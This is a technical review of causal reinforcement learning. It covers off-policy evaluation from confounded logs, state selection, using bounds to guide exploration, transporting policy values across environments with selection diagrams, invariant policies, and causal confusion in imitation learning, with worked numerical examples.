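If every action passes, inverse probability weighting and dynamic programming both give the policy's correct value from the log. Redrawing the graph matters because a policy can add arrows to it, as in the smoking example.

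The condition is weaker than the usual assumption of no unmeasured confounder. The earlier example with two tests and two actions shows the difference. Its equations, with the second action restored to the last one, are:

S₁ = U₁, X₁ = U₁ ⊕ U₄

S₂ = S₁ ⊕ X₁ ⊕ U₂, X₂ = U₂ ⊕ U₅

Y = S₁ ⊕ X₂ ⊕ U₃

U₁, U₂ and U₃ are each 1 with probability 0.1, and U₄ and U₅ are each 1 with probability 0.5. Each action shares a hidden cause with the test before it, which violates the usual assumption. But both actions still pass if the policy bases them on the first test. For the second action, the only paths to the reward run back through the second test, which blocks them because it is a collider. Holding the first test fixed also blocks them. For the first action, every path runs through the first test.

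Take the policy that sets X₁ equal to S₁ and X₂ to its opposite. Given the history, each recorded action is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so a record that matches the policy gets a weight of 1/(0.5 × 0.5) = 4. Two kinds of record match the policy and have a reward. In 20.25% of all records, S₁ and X₁ are 0 and X₂ is 1, and in 2.25%, S₁ and X₁ are 1 and X₂ is 0. The estimate is

4 × (0.2025 + 0.0225) = 0.9

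This agrees with the equations, which give Y = 1 ⊕ U₃ under the policy. The do-calculus gave the same value earlier, but here an analyst can use standard software once the graph passes the test.

If the second test also affected the reward, the path X₂ ↔ S₂ → Y would be open, and the analyst would have to include that test in the history. If a hidden cause linked the second action directly with the reward, no choice of history would block the path between them.

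### Choosing what counts as the state

These checks take the list of observed contexts as given, but in practice someone has to decide which recorded variables belong in the state. *A Graphical Approach to State Variable Selection in Off-policy Learning* (Andersen and Zhao, 2025) compares how two research traditions approach this choice. Researchers who study dynamic treatment regimes, which are medical policies with a few decisions, usually start by assuming that the recorded history accounts for all confounding. Researchers who study Markov decision processes usually assume that the state summarizes the whole system, and they rarely check whether the data are sufficient to answer the question. This approach is reasonable for chess or Go, where the state is obvious, but less so for setting prices.

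Andersen and Zhao give three graphical criteria that cover both traditions:

- Nested states: each state contains only new information and items from the previous state and action. A variable that the analyst has dropped can't come back.
- Memorylessness: the current state separates whatever the analyst dropped from the new variables that appear after the next action.
- Dynamic back-door: for each action, the state at that time blocks every path that enters the action through an arrowhead and leads to a later state variable or reward.

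If a state meets all three, and the usual positivity and consistency conditions hold, the analyst can evaluate a policy by multiplying its action probabilities by one-step frequencies from the log.

Treatment regimes often keep the whole history as the state. The first two criteria then hold automatically, and only the back-door criterion is in doubt. A Markov model discards most of the history, so its assumption of memorylessness can be false. In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, the reward is 1 exactly when the second action differs from the first test result, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A policy that uses only the unrelated second test result earns 0.5 on average, while one that uses the first can earn 1.

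Andersen and Zhao's main example is a shipping company that sets a weekly price for container slots. In their simplest graph, last week's price can serve as the state. In one of the three complications they then consider, staff hear about competitors' prices by word of mouth and adjust their own. Competitors' prices also affect bookings, which makes those prices a hidden confounder, and no choice of state works. In another, customers remember last week's price, so a state that omits it fails the memorylessness criterion.

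Ship capacity is the remaining complication. Port congestion affects both capacity and price, and the market trend affects both capacity and bookings. The company records capacity, but including it in the analysis creates new confounding because capacity is a collider between congestion and the trend.

Suppose, for example, that congestion and a strong market each occur in half of all weeks, independently. The company charges the high price when ports are congested, and capacity is large only when the market is strong and ports are clear. Bookings are 60, plus 40 in a strong market, minus 20 at the high price. Over all weeks, bookings average 80 at the low price and 60 at the high price, so the high price correctly appears to reduce bookings by 20. Among weeks with small capacity, bookings average 60 at both prices, because a low price in such a week means that ports were clear and the market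 must therefore have been weak. An analyst who adjusted for capacity would wrongly conclude that raising the price in those weeks does not reduce bookings.

Andersen and Zhao simulated all three complications and used policy iteration, a standard learning algorithm, to learn a pricing policy from the simulated logs. When the state failed one of the criteria, the learned policy could do worse than the staff's existing policy.

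### Adding the agent's own experiments

When no state is adequate, the agent can experiment, but experiments are costly and the log may be large. *Causal Reinforcement Learning using Observational and Interventional Data* (Gasse, Grasset and colleagues, 2021) gives an early method for combining experimental data with the log. The method is for processes in which the agent sees only part of the state, while the person who produced the log may have seen all of it.

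In the running example, a door has two buttons and a light. The light is red 60% of the time and green otherwise. Button A opens the door when the light is red, and button B opens it when the light is green. The agent is colorblind, so its best choice is A, which works 60% of the time. It has a log from someone who sees the color and presses A in 90% of red cases and 40% of green ones. In this log, the door opens after 77% of presses of A and 80% of presses of B, so B looks better.

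Gasse and colleagues fit a single model to both datasets. It has a hidden state, rules for how that state changes and what the agent observes, and a marker for whether a record comes from the log or from the agent's own trials. Both kinds of record share every part of the model except the rule for choosing actions, which may depend on the hidden state in the log but only on what the agent has observed in its own trials. After fitting the model by maximum likelihood, the agent uses it to predict the results of its own actions.

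The log restricts which models fit. With unlimited records, the success rate of A must be between 0.54 and 0.84, and that of B between 0.24 and 0.94. Assuming that the presses that didn't happen would all have failed, or all have succeeded, gives the same ranges. Suppose the agent presses each button ten times and is unlucky, with five successes for each. These results alone don't favor either button, but the log rules out a success rate of 0.5 for A. The estimate for A rises to 0.54, above B's 0.5, so the agent correctly chooses A.

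The paper proves that unlimited logged data always exclude some models that the agent's own trials might leave open. The proof also supports the claim that the resulting estimate approaches the truth as both datasets grow, which is weaker than the paper's description of the estimate as unbiased. The guarantee also weakens over long sequences. For the probability of a whole sequence of observations, the logged data allow a range whose width is 1 minus the product of the logged action probabilities. With two equally likely actions, that width is 0.999 after ten steps.

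Gasse and colleagues tested the method on the door and on the tiger problem, a standard puzzle in which an agent listens for noisy clues about which of two doors hides a tiger. Each test used 512 logged samples, a growing number of the agent's own trials and ten random seeds. The combined method learned an accurate model in both tests from fewer trials than an agent without the log, and from fewer than one that treated the log as its own experience. They report this gain as learning curves and give no summary number. In the door test, the agent without the log did well after only one or two trials, which they attribute to its starting parameters. In further tests with logs from perfect, terrible, random and biased demonstrators, the method did at least as well as the alternatives.

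These problems are tiny, with 32 possible hidden states and all probabilities stored in tables. Fitting hidden-state models is hard in general, as the paper acknowledges, and neither test shows whether the method would work on data such as hospital records.

### Using ranges to guide exploration

Another approach is to calculate the ranges first and use them to decide what to try. Bareinboim and colleagues base this approach on the upper confidence bound algorithm, a standard method for online learning. The algorithm adds a margin to each action's average reward so far, with a larger margin for actions it has seldom tried, and then takes the action with the highest total.

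Treating a confounded log as earlier trials can greatly slow this algorithm's learning. In a simulation of the clinic for a chronic disease, 5,000 of the doctors' records made treatment 1 look so good that the bias lasted until nearly the end of 10,000 rounds. An agent with no records found the better treatment much sooner.

The safer version uses the log only to limit the totals. If an action's total falls outside its range, the algorithm moves it to the nearest end of the range. Suppose that treatment 1 lowers the recovery rate by 0.3 instead of 0.1. The records then limit the recovery rate to between 0.1 and 0.3 for treatment 1, and between 0 and 0.8 for treatment 0. The agent starts with treatment 0, finds that about 40% of patients recover, and has no reason to try treatment 1, whose rate can't exceed 0.3. Over 10,000 patients, the theoretical limit on lost recoveries falls from about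 247 to about 1.3. With the original harm of 0.1, the range for treatment 1 goes up to 0.5, so the agent still has to try it and the log makes no difference.

Treated this way, the store's records put an upper limit on what each action can earn in a day. The manager's usual action, restocking when empty and not when full, earns at most 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.1 = 0.19. The unusual action could earn up to 0.91. An agent maximizing each day's profit would therefore try the unusual action first and find that it earns 0.82.

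When there are several decisions, each transition and the final reward have a range of this kind, and the ranges for later steps also account for earlier actions. In each round, the algorithm considers every model compatible with both these ranges and its own data, picks the one whose best policy has the highest expected reward, and follows that policy.

How much this helps depends on how often the demonstrator chooses each action. Bareinboim and colleagues calculate the ranges for a confounded version of their example with two treatments for alcohol dependence. Patients who start in condition 1 nearly always receive medication first. If they do, their true chance of then being in condition 0 is 0.426, and the range computed from the log is 0.419 to 0.434. If they receive behavioral therapy first, the true chance is 0.450, and the range is 0.007 to 0.992.

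Long horizons are also a problem for exploration. The upper bound on lost reward for the version without a log grows with the number of possible histories. With one yes-or-no state and one yes-or-no action per stage, there are 16 histories after two stages and about a million after ten. The ranges rule out some models but don't reduce the number of histories.

Gasse and colleagues object that earlier algorithms of this kind treat the calculated ranges as exact, although they come from a finite log. Their hidden-state model avoids this by weighing both datasets according to their size. But explicit ranges are easier to inspect and don't require guessing the number of hidden states. The cautious deep Q-network that Li, Zhang and Bareinboim published in 2025 also uses worst-case values at each step, but it learns only from a log.

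### Mediators and proxy variables

Recording extra variables can sometimes make experiments unnecessary. One such variable is a mediator, through which the action has all its effects. If no hidden cause of the action affects the mediator, the analyst can use the front-door formula within each state to correct the reward and transition tables, then solve the Bellman equation as usual.

Suppose the store's profit and next stock level depend on whether a delivery arrives, not on the order itself. A delivery arrives after 90% of orders and, because of mix-ups, on 10% of days without an order. In the raw records, the average profit is now 0.18 for every state and action. When the store is full, the manager orders on 10% of days. The average profit is 0.1 on days when the order and the delivery agree and 0.9 when they don't. The expected profit in a full store is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9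 = 0.82 with a delivery and 0.18 without one. Ordering gives an expected profit of 0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.756, and not ordering gives 0.244.

One can also record proxies, which are imperfect clues to the hidden cause. In the door example, suppose two sensors each report the light's color correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors, and neither affects the button or the door. Treating one sensor's report as the true color gives A a success rate of 0.72 instead of the correct 0.6.

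Using both sensors solves the problem. Among the logged presses of A, the analyst separates the cases by the first sensor's report:

| First sensor | Second sensor reports red | Door opens |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 75.9% | 93.1% |
| Green | 47.5% | 45.8% |

Both columns depend on the true share of red lights, so their values fall on a straight line with a slope of about 1.67. Over all records, whichever button the person pressed, the second sensor reports red 56% of the time. At that point on the line, the door opens 60% of the time, which is the correct value for A. The same method gives 40% for B.

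In a long process, the agent's earlier observations can serve as one clue and its current observation as the other, if they meet the same conditions and distinguish as many cases as the hidden state has values. Weak clues make the estimate sensitive to small errors. If the sensors were right only 55% of the time, the slope would be 10, so an error of one percentage point in the second sensor's rate would shift the estimate by ten points. If the evaluator has to make this correction at every step, the errors from each step also carry into the next.

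## When does an evaluation hold in a changed environment?

A policy's value is specific to an environment. People often collect data in one place and use the policy in another, or in the same place years later, and some mechanisms may differ. The old evaluation still holds if the policy's value doesn't depend on the mechanisms that changed.

### Marking what may differ

A selection diagram shows where two environments may differ. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) defines it as the causal graph that both environments share, plus an extra node for each mechanism that may differ between them. Each extra node has an arrow into the variable that the mechanism determines. Authors usually draw these nodes as squares, so □ → Z means that Z's function, or the distribution of its unobserved inputs, may differ.

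A square means that a variable's mechanism may differ between the two environments. Omitting a square, like omitting an arrow, is an assumption, in this case that the mechanism is the same in both. An analyst who puts a square on every variable doesn't assume that any mechanism is shared, but then the old data are useless and the value has to be estimated from the new environment's records.

It is easy to leave out a square that is needed. Park and Lee (2026) point out in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* that if a hidden cause changes, every variable it affects needs a square. They also warn that a variable may need a square even if its distribution is the same in both environments.

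### The simplest transport formula

Bareinboim and Pearl imagine a randomized trial in Los Angeles whose results doctors want to use in New York, where people are older on average. Age is the only thing that may differ, so the diagram has arrows from age and treatment to recovery, and a square pointing at age. With z for age group, and a star for quantities in New York, the derivation takes three steps:

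1. E\*[Y | do(x)] = Σ_z P\*(z | do(x)) · E\*[Y | z, do(x)], by splitting the patients by age.
2. = Σ_z P\*(z) · E\*[Y | z, do(x)], by Rule 3 of the do-calculus, since treatment can't change anyone's age.
3. = Σ_z P\*(z) · E[Y | z, do(x)], by Rule 1. The square counts as a variable that says which city a patient is in. Its only path to recovery runs through age, so holding age fixed blocks it.

The last factor comes from the Los Angeles trial. New York contributes only its age distribution, which a census could supply. For a policy that consults age, the formula becomes

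E\*_π[Y] = Σ_z P\*(z) Σ_x π(x | z) · E[Y | z, do(x)]

With invented numbers, suppose the trial found these recovery rates:

| Age group | Treated | Untreated | Share in Los Angeles | Share in New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 0.7 | 0.5 | 80% | 40% |
| Older | 0.2 | 0.4 | 20% | 60% |

In Los Angeles, treating everyone gives 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60 and treating nobody gives 0.48. In New York the same calculation gives 0.40 and 0.44, so the ranking reverses. Treating only younger patients is best in both cities, with values of 0.64 in Los Angeles and 0.52 in New York.

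Weighting the trial's records gives the same answers. Each record gets the usual weight π/b, multiplied by P\*(z)/P(z) to correct for age. If the trial used a fair coin, then out of every hundred patients it treated 40 younger ones, of whom 28 recovered, and left 10 older ones untreated, of whom 4 recovered. For the policy of treating only the young, the weights are 2 × 0.4/0.8 = 1 and 2 × 0.6/0.2 = 6, and the estimate is (28 × 1 + 4 × 6)/100 = 0.52. Ten older patients supply nearly half of that total, so the estimate will be noisier than one would expect from a trial of this size. If the trial had enrolled no older patients, no weights could correct the estimate.

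Reweighting by a variable that differs between the cities can give the wrong answer. Suppose the trial recorded reading skill instead of age. Skill has no effect on recovery, but it can depend on age, which nobody recorded. Both cities have equal numbers of younger and older people, so treating everyone gives a recovery rate of 0.45 in both. In Los Angeles, all of the younger people and none of the older people read well, while in New York 80% of each age group do. Reweighting the Los Angeles results by skill would give 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60 for New York, whereas the correct formula uses the Los Angeles average of 0.45 unchanged. In the diagram, skill is a collider between the square and age (□ → skill ← age → recovery), so recovery under treatment differs between the cities only if the analyst holds skill fixed.

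A third formula applies when the difference lies between treatment and recovery. Suppose a drug works by normalizing a blood marker, and New Yorkers respond to it less often. If no hidden cause links the marker with the drug or with recovery, then

E\*[Y | do(x)] = Σ_z P\*(z | x) · E[Y | z, do(x)]

where z is now the marker, and its weights come from New York's ordinary records. If the drug normalizes the marker in 80% of patients in Los Angeles and 50% in New York, and patients on the drug recover at rates of 0.9 with a normal marker and 0.3 without, the drug's value falls from 0.78 to 0.60.

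All three problems can produce data of the same form, so the choice of formula has to come from the diagram.

### Policies and several environments

Correa and Bareinboim solved the general problem for policies in 2020. Their algorithm accepts any list of datasets from any number of environments, including the new one. A dataset may come from undisturbed operation, from an experiment that fixed some variables, or from a period when a known policy, random or not, set them. Each dataset must cover all the variables in the graph.

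As within a single environment, the policy's value is transportable exactly when the actions' joint effect on the reward and its other ancestors is. As for g-identifiability, the algorithm needs one factor for each group of variables connected by two-headed arrows, and the policy itself supplies the factors for the actions. For each remaining group, the algorithm looks for a dataset that meets three conditions:

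- No variable in the group has a square for that environment.
- Nobody set a variable in the group when collecting the data.
- The standard identification algorithm can isolate the group's factor from the data.

In their opening example, a hospital wants to evaluate a protocol for two successive treatments. After the first treatment, x₁, doctors check for a secondary condition, z, and then decide on the second, x₂. Hidden causes link the first treatment with the condition and the second treatment with survival, so the hospital's own records are not enough. Two other hospitals have run controlled studies under different protocols. Survival may work differently at hospital A, and the secondary condition may arise differently at hospital B. The condition affects survival only through the choice of second treatment. The algorithm returns

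E\*_π[Y] = Σ π(x₁) · P_A(z | x₁) · π(x₂ | x₁, z) · E_B[Y | x₁, x₂]

Suppose the new protocol gives everyone the first treatment, then gives the second only to patients who have not developed the condition. If 30% of patients at A develop the condition after the first treatment, and survival at B is 80% with both treatments and 60% with only the first, the protocol's expected survival rate is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.74, which could not be calculated from either study alone.

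In their supplement, Correa and Bareinboim warn against running older algorithms on data collected under a policy as if an experimenter had fixed every action. For instance, if doctors used the secondary condition to choose the second treatment, patients who got both treatments are a selected group, and the condition's frequency among them is not its frequency under do(x₁, x₂).

The algorithm is complete, so when it fails, no other method could succeed with the same information. Failure means that the policy's value could be different in the new environment and can't be determined from the data. The policy may still do well there, and its value may even stay the same. The group that caused the failure also shows which information is missing. In another of their examples, a city plans a new home loan policy, and a hidden cause links the properties that people buy with whether they repay. The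 algorithm fails if the property mechanism may differ in every city that ran an experiment. The city's own records show which properties people buy, but the algorithm needs data on properties and repayment together.

### A stable cause and an unstable marker

The same kind of failure can occur with a single decision and a flawless trial. Suppose a disease has two equally common types, H = 0 and H = 1, and two drugs, each of which cures only the type with its own number. Nobody can observe the type. Doctors can observe an inherited variant S, which influences the type, and a blood marker W, which the disease produces:

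H = S ⊕ N, where N = 1 with probability 0.3

W = H ⊕ M, where M = 1 with probability 0.1

Y = 1 if X = H, and 0 otherwise

S is a fair coin that agrees with H in 70% of patients, and W agrees with H in 90%. The first hospital assigns drugs by coin toss and records S, W, X and Y. The second hospital differs only in its assay for the marker, which reverses most results, so M = 1 with probability 0.8 and W agrees with H in only 20% of patients.

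| Policy | Value at the first hospital | Value at the second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the drug that matches W | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Choose the drug that matches S | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Always choose drug 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Choose the drug that doesn't match W | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The selection diagram for the recorded variables has the arrows S → W, S → Y and X → Y, and a square pointing at W. It also has a two-headed arrow between W and Y because both depend on the hidden type.

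Take the policy of following S first. In the redrawn graph, S affects the action and the reward, while W affects neither. The value therefore requires only P\*(s) and E\*[Y | s, do(x)]. S has no square, so P\*(s) = P(s). Every path from the square to Y has a collider at W, and the policy doesn't use W, so those paths stay blocked and E\*[Y | s, do(x)] = E[Y | s, do(x)]. The value is

E\*_π[Y] = Σ_s P(s) · E[Y | s, do(X = s)] = 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.7

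and every term comes from the first hospital's trial.

Following W adds an arrow from W to the action, which makes W an ancestor of the reward. W and Y form one group, and W has a square, so the first hospital can't supply the group's factor. The value isn't transportable from the first hospital's experiments, as a comparison of two possible second hospitals proves. One has the new assay and the other kept the old one. Both fit the diagram, and any experiment at the first hospital has the same result whichever is real, but following W is worth 0.2 in one and 0.9 in the other. Other assays would give every value from 0 to 1.

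Reweighting the trial doesn't help. Half of the patients have W = 1 at both hospitals, so reweighting by W leaves the estimate at 0.9. An analyst who also used S would notice a change, since S and W agree in 66% of patients at the first hospital and 38% at the second. In the trial, following W succeeds 95.5% of the time when S and W agree and 79.4% when they don't. Reweighting by both therefore gives 0.38 × 0.955 + 0.62 × 0.794 = 0.855, still far from 0.2.

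The analyst could use that change in agreement to find the answer if they knew more about the assay. Let a be the share of patients at the second hospital in whom W agrees with H. If W depends on S only through the disease type, and the assay errs equally often for both types, then S and W agree in a share 0.7a + 0.3(1 − a) of patients. Setting this to 0.38 gives a = 0.2. Using two sensors to correct for a hidden color relies on the same idea. But the diagram also allows the assay to respond directly to the inherited variant. If W matched S in 38% of patients whatever their type, the second hospital's patients would look exactly the same, and the value of following W would be 0.38 × 0.7 + 0.62 × 0.3 = 0.452.

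A small trial at the second hospital would be more reliable. If doctors followed W for twenty patients, they could expect about 4 recoveries, compared with 14 if they followed S.

### Confounding and instability

The policy did badly because it relied on an input whose relation to the disease later changed. Confounding did not cause the bad result, because the first hospital randomized its drugs. The hospital's estimate of 0.9 was correct for its own patients.

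The two faults are independent. The chronic disease clinic's confounded records were misleading even about that clinic, and they would stay misleading in the same way as long as the doctors kept their habits. Randomizing the treatments would have solved the confounding, but it can't solve the problem with the marker, because no experiment at the first hospital measures the second hospital's assay.

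An evaluator can also face both faults at once. Bareinboim and Pearl show that if a hidden cause links action and reward, and the reward's mechanism may differ, then a perfect trial in the old environment and unlimited records from the new one still don't determine the action's value. Suppose the action equals a hidden fair coin in both places, and in the old environment the reward is 1 when action and coin differ. In the new environment the reward might be 1 only when they match, or it might always be 1. The new records show a reward every time in either case, because the action there always matches the coin. But a fixed action is worth 0.5 in one case and 1 in the other. (A small chance that the reward flips would again ensure positivity.)

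Whether a variable is a cause or a marker does not settle whether a policy should use it. S is safe here because nothing that links it to the disease has a square. If the second hospital's patients had a different ancestry, and the variant predicted their disease type less well, following S would be the unstable policy. In that case W and Y would both need a square, because the disease type affects both.

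Following W cures more patients than following S whenever W agrees with H in more than 70% of patients. At the first hospital, it cures 20 more in every hundred. Suppose the second hospital will adopt the new assay with probability p and otherwise keep the old one. Following W then has an expected value of 0.9 − 0.7p, which is higher than the 0.7 from following S if p is less than 2/7, or about 29%. An evaluator who cares about the average should follow W when p is below that threshold, but one who must guarantee a minimum should follow S. The marker is still useful under the new assay if the evaluator knows that the assay has changed, because doing the opposite of what W suggests has an expected value of 0.8.

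### Ranges for a new environment

When a value isn't transportable, the old data may still confine it to a range. Park and Lee call a value partially transportable if it falls within a range narrower than the full one in every model that fits the diagram and the source data. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) applies this idea to classifiers, treating a classifier's worst-case performance in an unseen environment as a special case. According to the paper, minimizing the error on the training data can lead to arbitrarily large errors after a shift. Guessing the disease type from W is a classification problem of this kind, with a worst-case accuracy of 0. Guessing from S has a worst-case accuracy of 0.7.

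Ranges are particularly useful to an agent that can still experiment after it arrives, because they tell it what not to try. Copying the best action from elsewhere is risky even when it is known exactly. Park and Lee (2025), in *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits*, give an example in which a blood pressure drug raises the rate of good outcomes from 40% to 60% in Houston but lowers it from 70% to 30% in Boston, because a hidden lifestyle factor is more common there. (These figures require the outcome to depend on blood pressure alone. The printed equation also includes a diabetes drug and gives different values.)

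Zhang and Bareinboim (2017) first studied how to transfer data between bandits, for particular graphs. Bellot and colleagues (2023) and Deng and colleagues (2025) handled general graphs but let the agent set only one variable at a time. Park and Lee let the agent set several at once, and include variables that it can't set.

In one of their examples from 2026, the agent can set A and B, B affects A, and both affect the reward. A hidden cause links A with the reward. In the source environment, experimenters randomized B and let A follow its own mechanism, which may differ in the new environment. The graph leaves six actions worth considering:

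| Action | Range from the source data | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Set B = 0 | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| Set B = 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.59 |
| Set A = 0, B = 0 | 0.17 to 1 | 1 |
| Set A = 1, B = 0 | 0.83 to 1 | 1 |
| Set A = 0, B = 1 | 0.30 to 0.79 | 0.55 |
| Set A = 1, B = 1 | 0.29 to 0.80 | 0.59 |

When the experimenters set B to 0, A was 1 in 83% of cases, and all of those cases earned the reward. Setting A to 1 as well would not have changed those cases, so the value of setting both is at least 0.83. This bound also holds in the new environment because setting A overrides the mechanism that may differ, and the reward's mechanism is the same in both environments. Actions that set only B leave A's mechanism in place, so the source data don't constrain their values in the new environment. The values of the last two actions can't exceed 0.80, which is below 0.83, so the agent can discard them before its first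 trial.

Actions that are impossible in the new environment can also set an upper limit on the value of the possible ones, because being able to set more variables never lowers the best achievable value. In another example, the agent can set only B, and the source data put the value of B = 1 between 0.28 and 0.81. According to the source experiments, an agent that could also set two other variables would achieve at most 0.77, so no available action can be worth more than 0.77.

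During learning, the agent caps its optimistic estimate of each action at the upper end of the range, as in the earlier method for confounded logs. Park and Lee prove that the agent never tries a discarded action and that, on average, it tries an action at most twice if the range rules that action out as the best. The losses from the remaining actions grow only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

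How much this saves in practice is less certain. The 2025 paper reported total losses that were 37% to 55% of those of a similar agent without source data. The 2026 paper corrects the assumptions of one bound, changes the learning rule and replaces those results. It also says that the original improvement in the example with the 0.77 cap did not show that the cap was responsible.

The guarantee also assumes that the source distributions are known exactly. In the table, the lower limit of 0.833 exceeds the last action's upper limit of 0.796 by only 0.037. The source experiment would need about 900 records for each setting of B for that gap to reach two standard errors. With 100 records per setting, the two estimates have about a one-in-four chance of coming out in the wrong order, in which case the agent keeps an action it could have discarded. In a problem where the best action's upper limit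 is below 1, sampling error could also make the agent discard the best action.

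## Do causally evaluated policies do better than correlation-driven ones after a shift?

A policy built on causal knowledge does better than a correlation-driven one when the shift breaks an association that the correlation-driven policy relied on. When the association survives, the causal policy may do worse because it omits a useful input. The two hospitals with different assays show both cases. Following the blood marker is better than following the inherited variant under the old assay, but much worse under the new one.

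The experiments so far only partly show how often real shifts do this kind of damage. In the experiments below, researchers never chose a policy by using the do-calculus to compute its value in a new environment. They tested related ideas, such as using only stable inputs or planning for the worst hidden confounder. Park and Lee's bandit method comes closer, since it carries ranges from one environment to another. But they report losses relative to an agent without the old data, not one that used the old data naively.

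### What makes a comparison fair

Both policies should learn from the same data and have the same variables to choose from. If only the causal method receives a helpful variable, or only the correlation-driven method receives a misleading one, the experiment measures the value of that information and not of causal reasoning. Researchers should also state which mechanism the shift changes, since their choice of shift can determine which method does better.

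The comparison depends on whether the policies stay fixed after training or keep learning, because an adapting policy may recover within a few dozen decisions from a shift that ruins a fixed one. It also depends on where the graph came from, because a graph that shows which inputs to distrust nearly gives the method the answer.

### Policies that use only stable inputs

*Invariant Policy Learning* (Saengkyongam, Thams and colleagues, 2021) studies a learner that has logs from several environments but no graph and no list of what differs between them. The learner looks for an invariant set of inputs, meaning that for a policy that uses only those inputs, the reward has the same distribution given the inputs in every environment.

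In their main example, a hidden variable U affects the reward. The learner records X₁, a noisy reading of U, and X₂, which affects the reward directly. The reading works differently in each environment: X₁ = γU + noise, where γ depends on the environment. To put invented numbers on this, let X₂, U and the noise be independent with mean 0 and variance 1, all normally distributed. Action 0 earns X₂ + U on average, and action 1 earns the negative of that. In training, γ = 1, and the best policy takes action 0 whenever X₂ + X₁/2 is positive. The invariant policy takes action 0 whenever X₂ is positive. Their values in a new environment are:

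| γ in the new environment | Policy using X₂ only | Policy using X₁ and X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| −1 | 0.80 | 0.33 |

The policy with both inputs performs better until the reading has lost three quarters of its strength, so it makes sense to keep the unstable input if the expected shifts are mild. Saengkyongam and colleagues acknowledge that such inputs can help in every environment if the environments don't differ too strongly. If γ is large and negative, however, the value of the policy with both inputs approaches −0.80.

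They prove that the best invariant policy does at least as well as any fixed action in every environment. They also prove that no policy has a better worst case if two further conditions hold. First, every hidden variable must affect the reward directly. Second, for each possible environment there must be another with the same distribution of inputs, in which the unstable inputs carry no information about the hidden variables.

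They also prove that if the recorded inputs account for every change in the reward between environments, the learner can pool all the data, train on every input as usual, and still get the best worst-case reward. This limits the case for causal methods, because invariance is useful only when a relevant variable is unrecorded.

The search for an invariant set has to account for the policy that produced the log. If that policy used X₁, the reward given X₂ would differ between environments even though X₂ is stable. The method therefore resamples the log to imitate a policy that ignores X₁, predicts the reward from X₂, and tests whether the prediction errors have the same average in each environment. It repeats this for every subset of inputs and returns the best policy that uses a subset that passes. The method assumes that any invariance in the training environments also holds in new ones,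 and no test on the training data can confirm that.

Saengkyongam and colleagues ran two simulations with the same structure as the example. In the first, they specified which input was stable, fitted both policies by the same regression to 10,000 records from two or six environments, and tested them in new environments without further learning. The invariant policy's regret, its shortfall from the best policy for each environment, stayed bounded. The other policy's regret was unbounded, and the gap could be large in environments far from the training ones. In the second simulation, the learner had to identify the stable input from 1,000 to 81,000 records. Over 500 repetitions, it usually accepted the right set, and it accepted wrong sets less often as the number of records increased.

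The comparison is fair in its data and available inputs, but its shifts come from the same model that the method assumes. A follow-up, *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization* (2023), weakens the requirement so that, roughly, only the effect of the action has to be stable, not the overall level of the reward. In a partly simulated study of mobile health messages, policies based on a stable set of inputs did better in new environments than policies that used the full context.

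### Imitators that learn the wrong cause

A policy can also cause a shift. Suppose a driver switches between stopping and moving once in every hundred video frames. A program that learns by imitation could match the driver in 99% of frames by repeating the previous action. If the program controlled a stopped car, the car would never move. In the training data, the previous action came from the driver, who was watching the road, but when the program drives, it comes from the program.

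In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine describe the general problem that an imitator sees everything the expert saw but doesn't know which inputs the expert acted on. Their solution trains policies for many possible causal graphs at once, then finds the right graph by running policies in the environment or asking the expert. The method therefore learns from data that plain imitation doesn't have. The tests were also easy. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that the number of graphs grows exponentially and that de Haan and colleagues had added the misleading variable to the environment by hand. They themselves write that they validated the solution only in simplified synthetic settings.

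Later methods needed less help. The copycat paper deals only with the previous action, which is often the misleading input, and its imitator learns entirely offline. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) varies the state in which each run starts and uses the results to mask misleading inputs. This requires no graph or further questions to the expert, but the mask may also remove some harmless inputs. On two simple control tasks, with five runs each, the resulting policy did nearly as well as one whose inputs the researchers had selected by hand, while plain imitation did poorly.

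More data doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Causal Machine Learning* describes a study of three robot tasks in which a program inferred what people wanted from their comparisons of pairs of robot behaviors. The program often relied on the wrong features even with many comparisons.

*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (November 2026) concludes that the problem is still unsolved. Some robot models tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the spoken or written instruction. Each such case has needed its own fix, and nobody has shown that a fix for one works for another. The general remedy is an older method called DAgger, in which an expert labels the situations the imitator gets into, but expert time is expensive.

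Some researchers reject the causal explanation and attribute the failures to feedback, which makes the situations the imitator faces drift away from those the expert faced. Whichever explanation is right, DAgger can remedy the failures without a causal graph. It works because the imitator's own actions produce the training situations, so the previous action no longer predicts the expert's next one.

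### Atari games with part of the screen hidden

The largest gap between causal and ordinary learners comes from the Atari tests that Li and colleagues ran on their cautious deep Q-network. They trained each learner for a million steps with part of the screen hidden, and repeated this with five random seeds. The table shows the learners' scores divided by the demonstrator's and averaged over the twelve games:

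| Learner | Source of training data | Relative score |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious network | Demonstrator | 1.04 |
| Standard network | Demonstrator | 0.10 |
| Standard network with memory | Demonstrator | 0.09 |
| Standard network | Its own play | 0.13 |

In Pong, the cautious network scored 21.0 and the standard network −20.8, practically the best and worst possible scores. The cautious network also beat the demonstrator in seven of the twelve games, although the demonstrator could see the whole screen. In Gopher, where a farmer protects carrots from a tunneling gopher, the demonstrator tracked the gopher while it was underground. The cautious network couldn't see the tunnel, so it waited near the center until the gopher surfaced, and scored 7,327 to the demonstrator's 5,481. Li and colleagues suggest that the demonstrator may have relied on irrelevant parts of the picture.

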